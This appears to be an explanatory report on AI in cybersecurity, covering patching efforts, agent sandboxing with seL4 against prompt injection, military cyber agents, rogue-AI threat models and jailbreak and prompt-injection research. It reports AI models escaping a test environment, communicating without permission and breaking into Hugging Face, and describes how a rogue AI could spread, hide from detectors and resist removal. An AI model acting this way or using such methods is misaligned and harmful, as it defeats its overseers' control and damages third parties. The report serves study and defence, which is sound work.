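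OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, tries to reduce maintainers' workload by sending people as well as reports. In its Patch the Planet project, engineers at the security company Trail of Bits reproduce each finding, remove duplicates and write patches for the maintainers to accept or reject. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says this review matters because AI models still produce many false positives. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counted 64 proposed code changes, of which maintainers had accepted 37. The engineers had also filed 51 reports of problems, and 19 had led to a fix. These rates are much better than Glasswing's, but they come from far fewer reports.

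Daybreak's largest repair so far involved PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. A security company called Calif found a critical flaw in it using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, found the flaw independently. In an October update, also titled *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI describes working for two months with PHP's maintainers and other companies to prepare the fix and protections for websites before the flaw became public. That two teams found the same flaw suggests that a criminal with a similar model could have found it too. The two months of work show how much human coordination a serious repair can take after AI finds the flaw.

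### Keeping attack skill inside controlled tests

Confirming a flaw takes some skill at attack, because the best proof is a working exploit. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that defenders should train AI to be good at hacking, while confining it to controlled tests.

The argument starts from the attacker's costs. Sophisticated attacks used to require weeks of expert labour, so criminals saved them for valuable targets. Suppose a month of an expert's time costs $10,000 and robbing a small dental insurer brings in $1,000. The attack would lose money. An AI agent that makes each attempt for $2 would break even if it succeeded once in 500 tries. Attackers could therefore profit from thousands of small organisations that were never worth attacking before, even if the agent failed almost every time.

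Zhuo and his co-authors don't expect AI developers' safeguards to keep attackers from getting agents that can exploit software flaws. A model that reasons well about code can work out new exploits even if its developer removed examples from the training data. Anyone who downloads a model can train away its refusals. Filters that check one request at a time can miss an attack split into harmless-looking steps. If attackers will have these agents anyway, they argue, defenders need their own to learn which flaws an attacker would use and fix those first.

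The paper makes three proposals. First, researchers should build tests that cover a whole attack, including stages that existing tests leave out, such as combining several exploits. Second, they should train agents on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks built for practice, instead of relying on fixed, human-written sequences of steps. An exploit on a range either works or fails, which gives the agent a clear signal to learn from. Third, these agents should never leave the ranges, which would be cut off from the internet and would log every action. Developers would use what the agents discover to write patches and to train "defensive-only" agents that detect, diagnose and repair, and they would release only the defensive agents.

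The third proposal carries most of the risk. Five months after the paper appeared, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The escape doesn't refute the proposal, because OpenAI's environment had a route to the outside and so fell short of what Zhuo and his co-authors ask for. But it shows that even a leading company with strong reasons to be careful can fail to contain its models.

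It is also unclear how far defence can be separated from attack. An agent must locate a flaw to repair it, and will struggle to confirm that the flaw is real if it cannot build an exploit. Anthropic separates the two by permission, giving different customers the same model with different safeguards. The Hacker News reports that, in one test of 50 attack tasks, the safeguards for defensive users stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on 46. The safeguards for customers approved to carry out test attacks stopped it on none, and it completed 34. This approach depends on checking customers properly and on nobody stealing the model.

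### Telling real alarms from false ones

Some flaws will stay open, so defenders also need to notice when someone uses one. Intrusion detection works in two main ways.

*Signature-based detection* compares activity with a list of known signs of attack, such as the exact contents of a malicious file or the address of a server that criminals have used. False alarms are fairly rare, but this method would have missed the thief's image file because nobody had seen it before. Zhuo and colleagues expect AI attackers to make signatures even less useful, since an agent can vary its methods from one target to the next.

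*Anomaly-based detection* learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm when activity departs from it. This is how the insurer noticed the X-ray server sending out so much data. The method can catch an attack nobody has seen before, but it also raises alarms for a faulty backup or a new clinic uploading ten years of records in one evening. A thief can avoid detection by taking so little each night that the traffic looks normal.

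False alarms matter so much because attacks are rare. Suppose the insurer's network produces 1,000,000 events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and 10 of them are hostile. If the detector catches 99% of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and about 10 correct ones.

- True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, or about 10 a day.
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 = 999.99, or about 1,000 a day.
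- Share of alarms that are real: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 999.99) = 0.0098, or about 1%.

A technician who picks an alarm at random will find nothing wrong 99 times out of 100. Checking every alarm at ten minutes each would fill 21 eight-hour shifts a day, so people begin to skim, or to assume that a faulty backup is the cause. Catching all 10 hostile events instead of 99% of them would barely help, because the 1,000 false alarms would remain. Cutting the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to one in 100,000 harmless events, would leave about 10 false alarms alongside the 10 true ones.

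AI can help with *triage*, which means checking each alarm before a person sees it. An agent can check whether a backup was due, read the server's recent history and compare the destination with earlier transfers. Suppose it correctly dismisses 95% of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 5% of the real ones. About 50 false alarms and 9.4 real ones remain, so roughly one in six is now real, and a person can check them all in about ten hours.

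However, the agent also dismisses one real alarm every two days. This may be tolerable, because most intrusions set off more than one alarm. The insurer's thief needed four nights, and a defender had to detect the theft on only one of them. But an attacker who learns what the agent considers harmless could disguise every step in the same way, and the agent would then dismiss all the alarms. The agent also has to read file names and messages that the attacker may have written, which exposes it to prompt injection. AI agents did help Hugging Face's staff detect and stop the July intrusion, so this kind of triage can work against an AI attacker.

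### Whether AI is better at detection than at deception

Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cybersecurity policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks AI will favour defenders for a more basic reason. *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, 2026) describes the attacker's job as deception and the defender's as detection. Language models are very good at recognising patterns and at producing more of what they have seen. Fooling a skilled defender takes originality, which he thinks models are poor at. They also make things up, which is dangerous for an attacker who must stay hidden.

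Maschmeyer distinguishes efficiency, meaning carrying out more attacks faster, from effectiveness, meaning reliably getting into a chosen system and achieving something there. He accepts that AI makes attackers more efficient, but expects it to make them more effective only when small groups attack poorly defended targets. Defenders gain both efficiency and effectiveness, and he expects their gains to grow with the stakes, because large organisations have more data for AI to learn from. He calls the difference between defenders' and attackers' gains the "Automation Gap".

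He tests the theory on three well-known cases:

- XBOW's AI topped HackerOne's leaderboard in 2025, but a researcher who looked through its findings thought many of them fairly basic.
- A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude that year to attack about 30 organisations. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, succeeded against only a few targets, and sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not exist.
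- A small group used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes from the Mexican government. It needed more than 1,000 prompts to do so, and a month earlier human hackers had taken over 15 times as much.

These cases fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. Maschmeyer chose incidents that had made headlines, and two of the original reports gave almost no technical detail. All three cases also predate the release of Mythos Preview to Glasswing's partners. His claim about large organisations also needs qualifying, because a network with ten times as many harmless events produces ten times as many false alarms at the same error rate. The AI therefore has to become more accurate as the network grows to keep the number of false alarms from rising.

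The strongest reply is that many attackers don't need to deceive anyone for long. Zhuo and colleagues describe a criminal who wants money and doesn't care whose. An efficient method can be effective for that criminal even if it usually fails. A method that fails against 29 organisations in 30 is a poor way to rob one particular bank, but it could still rob hundreds of small firms if tried on 10,000. Maschmeyer agrees that small organisations will suffer most, but he is mainly interested in conflict between states, where attackers want particular secrets from particular places.

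A rogue AI looking for computers to run on would be more like the criminal. It could use almost any machine, so strong defences at banks and ministries would not stop it from running on neglected office computers. If Maschmeyer is right, defensive AI would best protect the systems that a rogue AI needed least. Those defences would still matter a great deal if the AI's aims required a power grid or a large data centre.

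Maschmeyer says his prediction holds only if both sides adopt AI, the technology does not change fundamentally, and owners patch the flaws that AI finds. If patching remains slow, he writes, attackers may win even though the technology suits defenders better. Glasswing's backlog of 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch suggests that patching is still slow, at least in open-source software.

### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

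Some attacks will get past both patches and alarms, but a defender can still limit the damage. The dental insurer's thief would have taken only X-rays if nobody had stored a database password on the same server. AI agents need similar limits because they read text from strangers and often have more access than their task requires. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) tested a way to enforce those limits from outside the model.

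A *kernel* is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program can access. Most kernels are too large to check completely. seL4 has only about 10,000 lines of code, and its developers have computer-checked mathematical proofs that, in certain configurations, it meets its specification and keeps programs apart. Programs on seL4 can act only through *capabilities*, which are like keys that nobody can copy, each opening one thing and permitting only certain uses of it. Alhindi gave each agent its own compartment and a separate capability for each function it was allowed to use. The model could still choose any action, but the kernel blocked any call for which the agent held no capability.

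He tested this on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office and banking tasks that contain prompt injections. He ran each of the 249 attack cases three times, for 747 runs. Attacks succeeded in 358 runs (48%) when the agent held capabilities for every function, and in 52 (7%) when it held only those its task needed.

The kernel accounts for only part of the reduction. Of the 358 attacks that had succeeded, it stopped 233 by refusing a call that the attack needed. Another 90 failed for other reasons, such as the model not following the hidden instruction that time. The remaining 35 succeeded again, and 17 that had failed before now succeeded, for a total of 52. The restricted agent also completed fewer of its ordinary tasks, 58% compared with 68%, though the difference was not statistically significant.

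Alhindi then simulated an agent entirely under hostile control by replacing the model with a script that made every call an attacker would want. This is closer to the case of a rogue AI, which would need no hidden instruction to misbehave. The script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases when every function was available. The kernel stopped 181 of those 248 attacks when the script had only the restricted set, and 67 got through.

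All the attacks that got through used only functions the task required. An agent that pays bills must be able to send money, and the kernel cannot determine whether the recipient is the electricity company or a thief. Stopping these attacks requires also checking each payment, for example against a list of approved recipients.

A group of agents can be unsafe even when each one is properly restricted. Alhindi built a team of five agents to pay a firm's suppliers. Only one could read email, and it had no access to the bank, but it could pass text to a second agent, which could pass it to the agent that kept the list of suppliers' accounts. In 7 of 40 runs, an instruction hidden in an invoice travelled along this chain and changed a supplier's bank details. Because seL4 needs a complete list of which components may communicate with each other before the system starts, Alhindi could trace the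 dangerous route in advance. He replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier's name. In 40 more runs, no part of the instruction reached any agent.

The results come from favourable conditions. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. The permissions came from AgentDojo's own solutions to each task, whereas someone setting up a real agent would have to guess what it will need and would probably allow more. Alhindi also ran seL4 on an emulated computer, in a configuration that the proofs do not cover. The kernel's refusals do not depend on the model being weak or cooperative, so they should hold against a more capable model unless it finds a way around the kernel, such as a hardware fault. They apply only on machines that run seL4, and most software used to build agents cannot yet run on it without changes.

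## The case that attack-capable AI adds to the danger

Alhindi's experiments limited what an AI agent could do if it turned hostile. A hunter AI, by contrast, would need wide access to other people's machines and the ability to stay on them. Some writers argue that building such a system, even for protection, creates the hazard its builders fear.

The July 2026 intrusion is their best example. OpenAI was testing its models' attack skill to decide what safeguards they needed. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board, and testing resumed. The company now calls the episode a "warning shot".

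OpenAI's protective purpose did not prevent the harm. Refusing to build AI weapons would not have prevented it either, because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a general-purpose model. The case against AI built specifically for attack therefore needs a separate argument.

### From state weapon to loss of control

Dubber and Lazar (2025), of the Australian National University, make the most detailed argument in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. A MAICA is a fully autonomous AI agent that plans and carries out computer attacks for a state. Dubber and Lazar think military ethicists have worried too much about killer robots and too little about software. A robot that escapes control soon runs out of fuel or ammunition, but a program needs neither and can copy itself.

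Their disaster scenario starts with a government that wants to threaten another country's electricity, water or fuel. The government might also want an autonomous agent as a "dead hand", a system that would retaliate even if an enemy had destroyed the government or cut it off from the network. This would particularly suit small states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Since rivals are likely to be building agents too, each government has a reason to deploy its own before testing it properly. The agent might then go beyond its mission, or it might escape from the laboratory before the government meant to use it.

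In Dubber and Lazar's example, a government tells such an agent to disrupt another country's election and leaves it to decide which machines to attack and when. The agent breaks into the electoral commission, reads in the commission's documents that officials print the voter rolls a week before polling day, and wipes the servers and backups the day before printing.

In June 2025 there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a MAICA. Dubber and Lazar found AI tools that could carry out every stage of an attack except the last, in which the agent has to choose its own actions towards a goal. A year later, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had run "end to end". The agents' goal was to get the answers to a test, which is far less serious than attacking a power grid, but they planned and carried out the break-in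 without human direction.

The claim that a MAICA would be hard to recall has less support. Dubber and Lazar expect it to spread copies of itself or to divide its model among many machines, like the rogue AI that Gruetzemacher imagines. It would store each piece in several places, so that if a defender cleaned one machine, the others could keep working without it and make a new copy of what was lost. The July intrusion did not test this, because OpenAI was still running the models and could stop them by ending the tests. Dubber and Lazar concede that a divided model would run slowly, since its pieces would have to exchange data over unreliable connections, but they consider this an engineering problem that a well-funded state could solve within a few years.

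Dubber and Lazar argue that a model's size would not necessarily give its copies away, since thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large companies before anyone noticed. They add that a careful agent would install itself in full only on a few powerful, idle machines and leave tiny loader programs elsewhere. That would make it harder to notice but also easier to shut down, because the loaders are useless once defenders have found the few machines that hold the model.

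The paper proposes three remedies:

- **Stop the agents from spreading.** States should not leak them or hand them to proxy groups, and researchers should weigh the risks before publishing capable attack models.
- **Build better defences.** These include detectors designed for power and water systems, and ways to disable an agent after detecting it. Defenders might feed it corrupted data, or lure pieces of it into isolated decoy machines.
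- **Prepare to manage without computers.** Operators should divide their networks into separate parts, keep manual controls and store essential records on paper.

Dubber and Lazar therefore want more research into ways to attack AI, although their decoys are closer to Mantis than to a hunter. This research carries a risk that the paper does not discuss, because anyone testing a way to disable a MAICA needs something like a MAICA to test it on.

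They also doubt that an international ban would work. A state cannot show inspectors its exploits without making them worthless, and criminals would ignore the ban. This weakens the paper as an argument for restraint, because if other states will build these agents regardless, a government that holds back reduces the number of dangerous agents but still faces the rest.

### The first Hacker-AI

Unlike Dubber and Lazar, who fear a weapon that goes wrong, Erland Wittkotter fears one that works as its owner intends. In *Hacker-AI and Digital Ghosts* (2022), Wittkotter, by his own account a self-taught practitioner, defines two types of "Hacker-AI". Type I is a hacker's tool that would find vulnerabilities and write exploits, and would probably stay on the hacker's own servers. Type II operates on victims' devices with administrator privileges, hides there and resists every attempt to remove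 it.

Wittkotter claims that the first Hacker-AI "could be the only one". Once on a device, it would have strong reason to block or absorb later ones, including those from other countries. It could spread around the world unnoticed within minutes, then leave governments unable to act. He infers that striking first would give a large advantage, because the victims could not easily remove the system or prove who had sent it. Rival countries might come to believe their survival depended on being first.

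He does argue for some of this. Like Zhuo and colleagues, he thinks hacking suits automation because success is easy to test. A defender also has to fix every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Operating systems share many basic ideas, so a way of hiding in one may suggest a way of hiding in another.

But Wittkotter assumes Hacker-AI's most important abilities: getting past any device's access controls, stealing passwords and encryption keys without leaving traces, hiding from all methods of detection, and becoming impossible to remove. A program that nobody can detect or remove would be hard for a later one to displace, so the claim about the first system mostly repeats the assumption. He acknowledges there is no evidence that such a system exists.

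A commenter on the post objected that the program would have to fool many different detectors, since a single public discovery could expose it. Wittkotter answered that there are at most about 10,000 detection setups and that the program could tamper with them. Even half that number would be a serious obstacle. If 5,000 setups each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing the program and worked independently, the chance that all of them would miss it is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%. His better answer is that they may not be independent, because a program that controls the operating system could deceive every detector that relies on it. The July agents were much worse at hiding than such a program would be, and Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring caught them within days.

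The first-strike argument could also persuade governments to build a Hacker-AI, which Wittkotter does not want. If the first one really could shut out all the others, a government might conclude that it should build one before its rivals did. Wittkotter himself proposes only defensive countermeasures, such as security hardware kept separate from the main processor.

### Distrust among AI developers

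Planning an attack can do damage even if nobody carries it out. The AI researcher Andrew Critch made this argument in 2022 against an idea he had heard from dozens of people worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. They feared that if other projects kept running after someone built a safe AGI, one of them would eventually build an AGI that wiped out humanity. They thought the first developer should therefore use its safe AGI to shut the others down by force, which they called a *pivotal act*. One way to do this would be to hack into competitors' systems and destroy their data.

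Critch predicted that a company with this plan would run into trouble long before it carried out the attack. It would have to hire people who tolerated treating the rest of the world as an adversary, and other organisations would not want to work with it. As the company grew, its staff would start to distrust one another. People who left would tell others about the plan, so competitors would learn that the company was willing to break into their systems. The competitors would then have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety, and to race to build a powerful system first. If the company did build one, it would be under pressure to use it before anyone could intervene.

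He also thought the plan's supporters were wrong to assume that the developer must act alone. A company close to AGI could show influential outsiders who had doubted the danger what its systems can do, and they could help bring in regulation.

Critch predicted how people would behave but offered no cases to test his predictions. By his own account, the leading AI companies did not seem to hold the view he was arguing against. A hunter AI would also have a different target, a system that nobody controls. But that might not reassure a competitor, because software that can find and stop one model on any machine could probably be adapted to stop another, and outsiders would have only the owner's word that it never would be.

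Supporters of attack-capable AI can reply that prevention may fail and someone would then have to act. Critch agrees, and he thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse. One emergency he has in mind is an AI that has leaked onto the internet. But he objects to AI developers planning to build these weapons themselves. A public body acting under agreed rules would presumably frighten competitors less than a project inside one company.

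A pulse device also has an advantage over a hunter, because it cannot copy itself or choose a new target. But someone has to know where to aim it, and a rogue AI spread across thousands of home computers would give it no good target. The reply is a good reason to prepare for an emergency, but supporters of a hunter still have to explain why the preparation should include an AI that breaks into computers.

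Restricting AI with attack skills also hinders defenders. When Hugging Face began to analyse the July intrusion, it sent records of the attack to leading commercial models. Their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days.

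### When attack tools get out

Critics of attack-capable AI often assume that a weapon built for defence will not stay with the defenders, and the history of state hacking tools gives them good reason. The US National Security Agency (NSA) built a tool called EternalBlue that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. According to Fortune (2017), a group called the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and published it online. In May 2017 attackers used it in WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. Fortune reported that WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers. Dubber and Lazar put the damage from WannaCry and NotPetya, another program that spread that year, at more than $14 billion, although neither program could adapt to what it encountered.

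Microsoft had issued a patch two months before WannaCry, so the victims were mostly people who had not installed it. Attackers could still exploit unpatched machines for years afterward. *End to end hacking with language models* (2024) describes a July 2023 exercise in which an agent running on GPT-4 used EternalBlue to take over a Windows 7 computer. The exercise was easy, and a person approved each command, but the agent was using a stolen government weapon that had become common knowledge.

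Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed the government for stockpiling flaws and compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Blame NSA for WannaCry* accepts the comparison but finds no evidence that the NSA was hoarding hundreds or thousands of flaws it did not use. It says the agency was exploiting a small number of very useful ones. That is a fair defence against the charge of stockpiling, but it doesn't reduce the danger of theft, because a small collection can also leak and a thief would prefer the useful flaws.

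Insiders can also sell the hacking tools they are supposed to guard. Peter Williams, a manager at a US defence contractor, stole eight components of such tools over three years and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026), the contractor meant to sell the components only to the US government and selected allies. The broker advertises to customers that include the Russian government.

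The origin of Coruna, an iPhone hacking kit, is less certain. Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, cites a TechCrunch report in which two former employees of the contractor L3Harris said that its Trenchant division built at least part of the kit. The report's explanation for the leak, that an employee sold the kit to Russia, is speculation.

These cases show that owners can lose control of attack tools even when they have strong reasons to protect them. The cases do not show how often this happens, because the public rarely hears about tools that stay secret.

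There has already been a similar case with AI. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private online chat group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information from an earlier leak to guess where the model was hosted. They reportedly did not use it for attacks. They also seem to have been able to use the model without having a copy of its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off. David Lindner, a security executive, thought a leak was almost inevitable once thousands of people had access. He also concluded that China must already have gained access, but that was a guess.

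A stolen copy of the weights would be worse than a stolen exploit. EternalBlue depended on one flaw and stopped working wherever someone installed the patch. A model that can find new flaws would remain useful to a thief after defenders had fixed all the old ones.

On the other hand, attack skill now spreads quickly without theft. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in its tests the best models anyone can download matched the attack skill of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For much of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The most capable downloadable model was GLM-5.2, the one Hugging Face had used to investigate its intruders. AISI cautions that downloadable models may not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If they do keep pace, a thief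 who stole a leading model would gain less than a year's head start.

That weakens the leak argument against AI that merely has attack skill. But a hunter's builders would also have trained it to spread, survive removal and work without supervision, and would have combined those abilities into one working system. Anyone who stole it would get the integration that Dubber and Lazar regard as the main thing still missing from a MAICA.

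A rogue AI might also steal the AI sent to hunt it. The hunter has to work on machines that the rogue AI controls, and the rogue AI could copy whatever arrives there. The hunter's owners could keep the model in a guarded data centre and send only small, limited tools to the infected machines. But the hunter would then need a working network, which Gruetzemacher would shut down first.

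## Whether an attacker must be as capable as its target

Keeping a hunter in a data centre and sending only small tools to infected machines works only if a small tool can beat a much more capable AI. Supporters of attack-capable AI argue that it can, much as a virus can kill a far more complex host, because an attacker needs only one flaw that its target has missed. The thief who robbed the dental insurer knew about one missing check, but did not know the network better than the insurer's own staff did.

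The claim is that an attacker can reliably defeat a target with greater general ability if the target has a flaw that the attacker can find and use before the target repairs it. The *capability gap*, the difference in general ability between an attacking AI and its target, may still matter, since a more capable target probably leaves fewer flaws and a more capable attacker probably finds more of them. The worry is that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would also find its own flaws first.

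An attacker can target an AI's judgement by giving it something to read or respond to that makes it choose badly, as the Mantis decoys did. The attacker can also target the computers the AI runs on, using a flaw in the operating system or another program to stop the AI whatever it would have chosen to do. Greater ability might well improve an AI's judgement, but it doesn't by itself fix flaws in the software the AI runs on. A very capable model on a poorly maintained server is exposed to all of that server's flaws until it finds and fixes them.

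### Many tries and many steps

Two short calculations pull in opposite directions. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of at least one success in 300 tries is then about 95%:

1 − 0.99^300 = 1 − 0.049 = 0.951

An attacker that fails 99 times in 100 will therefore almost certainly win in the end, if failure costs it nothing.

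Now suppose an intruder has to get through 32 steps without anyone noticing, and one mistake ends the attack. If it has a 90% chance at each step, it will succeed about 3% of the time. If it has a 99% chance at each step, it will succeed about 72% of the time:

0.90^32 = 0.034 and 0.99^32 = 0.725

Here a modest difference in skill at each step decides the outcome, so the more capable attacker has a huge advantage.

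The number 32 comes from a simulated company network that AISI uses to test AI models. A human expert would need about 20 hours to take it over. According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. If every step were equally hard and independent, a 30% completion rate would require a success rate of about 96% per step. But the network had no active defenders and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so the test measured whether they could carry out the steps at all, which would be harder to do unnoticed.

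The right calculation depends on the task. An attacker searching a program's code for flaws, or testing hostile messages on a copy of the target, can fail thousands of times in private. But an attacker moving through a network that a rogue AI is watching has to get a long series of steps right, and its first mistake may alert the AI.

Neither calculation is realistic, because real tries are not independent. Suppose one machine in 100 has a flaw that the attacker knows how to use, so the attacker has a 1% chance of getting into a randomly chosen machine. If it tries 300 different machines, it has about a 95% chance of getting into at least one. If it tries the same machine 300 times, its chance is still 1%, because trying again doesn't change whether the machine has the flaw.

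Experiments show the same effect in a milder form. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write prompt injections and tested it on GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model. A single injection worked 18.3% of the time. With ten tries, at least one worked in 45.0% of cases, compared with about 87% if each try had independently had an 18.3% chance. Presumably some cases were easy for the attacker and others were nearly hopeless even with repeated tries.

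Dependence between steps can help an intruder that must pass many of them. Suppose nine out of ten networks are unmonitored, and the tenth catches every intruder immediately. The average chance of passing any given step is still 90%, but the intruder now completes all 32 steps 90% of the time instead of 3%. This helps criminals, who can rob the nine unmonitored networks. It would help a hunter much less, because a capable rogue AI would presumably monitor every machine it occupied.

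An attacker can also learn from a failed attempt and improve the next one, and a target that notices the attempt can fix the weakness it was aimed at. A calculation that assumes every attempt has the same chance of success leaves out both effects.

### Weak programs that beat the best Go player

The clearest case of a weak attacker beating a strong target comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. The attacking program lost to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was playing at a strength well beyond any human's.

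The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats every human, and ordinary humans beat the attacker, so the three cannot be ranked on a single scale of ability. The attacker was a poor Go player that had learned to exploit one weakness in KataGo.

Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues instead had their program play against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained it only on its own turns, so that it learned to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. During training, it had access to the move KataGo would play in any position, but not to the internals of KataGo's network. It began with random moves and would have lost every game against the full-strength program, so the researchers started it against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved it to a stronger version each time it began to win regularly. Training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

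The attacker won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo treated such rings as almost impossible to capture. It typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring. Searching more positions helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions before each move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

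People could also learn the attacker's strategy. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then beat KataGo without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the ring trick to its training, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether this kind of repair lasts. They tried three defences, and new attackers beat all of them:

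- KataGo's own extra training made it immune to the original attacker. After more practice against the repaired version, that attacker went from winning no games to winning 92%, at 8% of the computing cost of the defence.
- The researchers next put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a new trick and KataGo learned to stop it. The last attacker still won 42% of games when KataGo searched heavily, and 90% in easier conditions.
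- They also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case the old design was to blame. It lost 78% of games to an attacker that had practised against it.

Nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the same ring, which a beginner can learn to avoid. The defences did make attacks harder, though. One new attacker won 81% of games when KataGo used moderate search, but only 4% when it searched eight times as much. Tseng and colleagues also found that it is easy to stop any attack that doesn't change. Attackers had the advantage because they could practise again after each repair.

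A hunter's builders might or might not be able to practise on their target. If the rogue AI is a copy of a known model, its developer still has the original and can practise on it in private for as long as necessary. If the rogue AI has rewritten itself, they would be practising on the wrong target. When Wang and colleagues tried their attacker on two other superhuman Go programs without further training, it won 6.1% of games against one and 3.5% against the other. Those win rates are remarkable for such a bad player, but too low to rely on in a hunter.

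Go is also an unusually controlled setting, with fixed rules and an opponent that never changes during the attack. FAR.AI, the research organisation behind much of this work, argued that these conditions should have made KataGo easier to defend, so broader systems would probably be exploitable too. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), it estimated a 35% chance that nobody would ever solve the problem and a 20% chance of a solution before AI transforms society. FAR.AI acknowledged that these estimates were subjective. Language models have since become much harder to fool.

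### When the target is the more capable model

Language models are more like the systems people fear than Go programs are, and a large study of them is evidence against the claim. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had AI attackers *jailbreak* other models, which means getting them to do things their developers trained them to refuse. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 targets ranging from small downloadable models to leading commercial ones.

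The researchers first retrained the attackers to remove their refusals, so that unwillingness to attack would not be mistaken for inability. Each attacker then tried to get answers to 50 harmful requests, using up to four methods that imitate human persuasion, such as role play and emotional appeals. It had up to 25 tries at each request. For each pair of attacker and target, the researchers used the success rate of the most effective method.

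They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Because a rise from 90% to 95% means more than a rise from 50% to 55%, they converted each score *s* to ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)) before comparing. The capability gap *d* is the attacker's converted score minus the target's. For a typical target, they fitted this curve:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(1.73*d* − 0.79))

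The curve is shaped like a stretched S, near 100% when the attacker is far ahead and near zero when it is far behind. A few invented exam scores show how steeply it falls in between:

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap *d* | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 0.98 | 71% |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | −0.98 | 8% |
| 60% | 90% | −1.79 | 2% |

An attacker that scores 20 points below its target on the exam is about a quarter as successful as it would be against a target with the same score. Panfilov and colleagues expect human testers to become less effective against future models for the same reason.

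Still, 8% of 50 requests is four. That is enough for an attacker who will accept any forbidden answer, but useless to one who needs a particular answer, such as a hunter that has to make the rogue AI stop.

Four early Llama models, made by Meta, are exceptions to the curve. They resisted attack far better than their exam scores predicted, probably because of the way Meta had trained them to refuse. A model's general ability is therefore only a rough guide to how well it resists. The attackers were general-purpose models with no special training in attack, and Panfilov and colleagues warned that a weak model with such training might do much better than the curve predicts.

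The small attacker that Yin and colleagues built had that kind of training. They started from a model with only 4 billion parameters and rewarded it whenever one of its prompt injections worked. When they trained it directly against GPT-5.6-Terra, every attempt failed, so it got no rewards and learned nothing. They then trained it against a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, before moving it up to GPT-5.6-Luna and finally Terra. It reached its 45.0% success rate against Terra only after this progression.

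The choice of practice targets strongly affected the results. Skipping Luna cut the result against Terra to 1.6%. Starting with GPT-4o-mini, an older and easier target than GPT-5-nano, cut the result against Luna from 87.5% to 1.4%. An attacker has to win occasionally at each stage to learn, as the Go attacker did as it worked up through older versions of KataGo.

The attacker trained on Terra also transferred to new targets better than the Go trick did. Without further training, it beat GPT-6-Luna within ten tries in 47.3% of cases. It had some success against five other models it had not trained against, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, which is far from Google's best-defended model.

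### When attackers improvise

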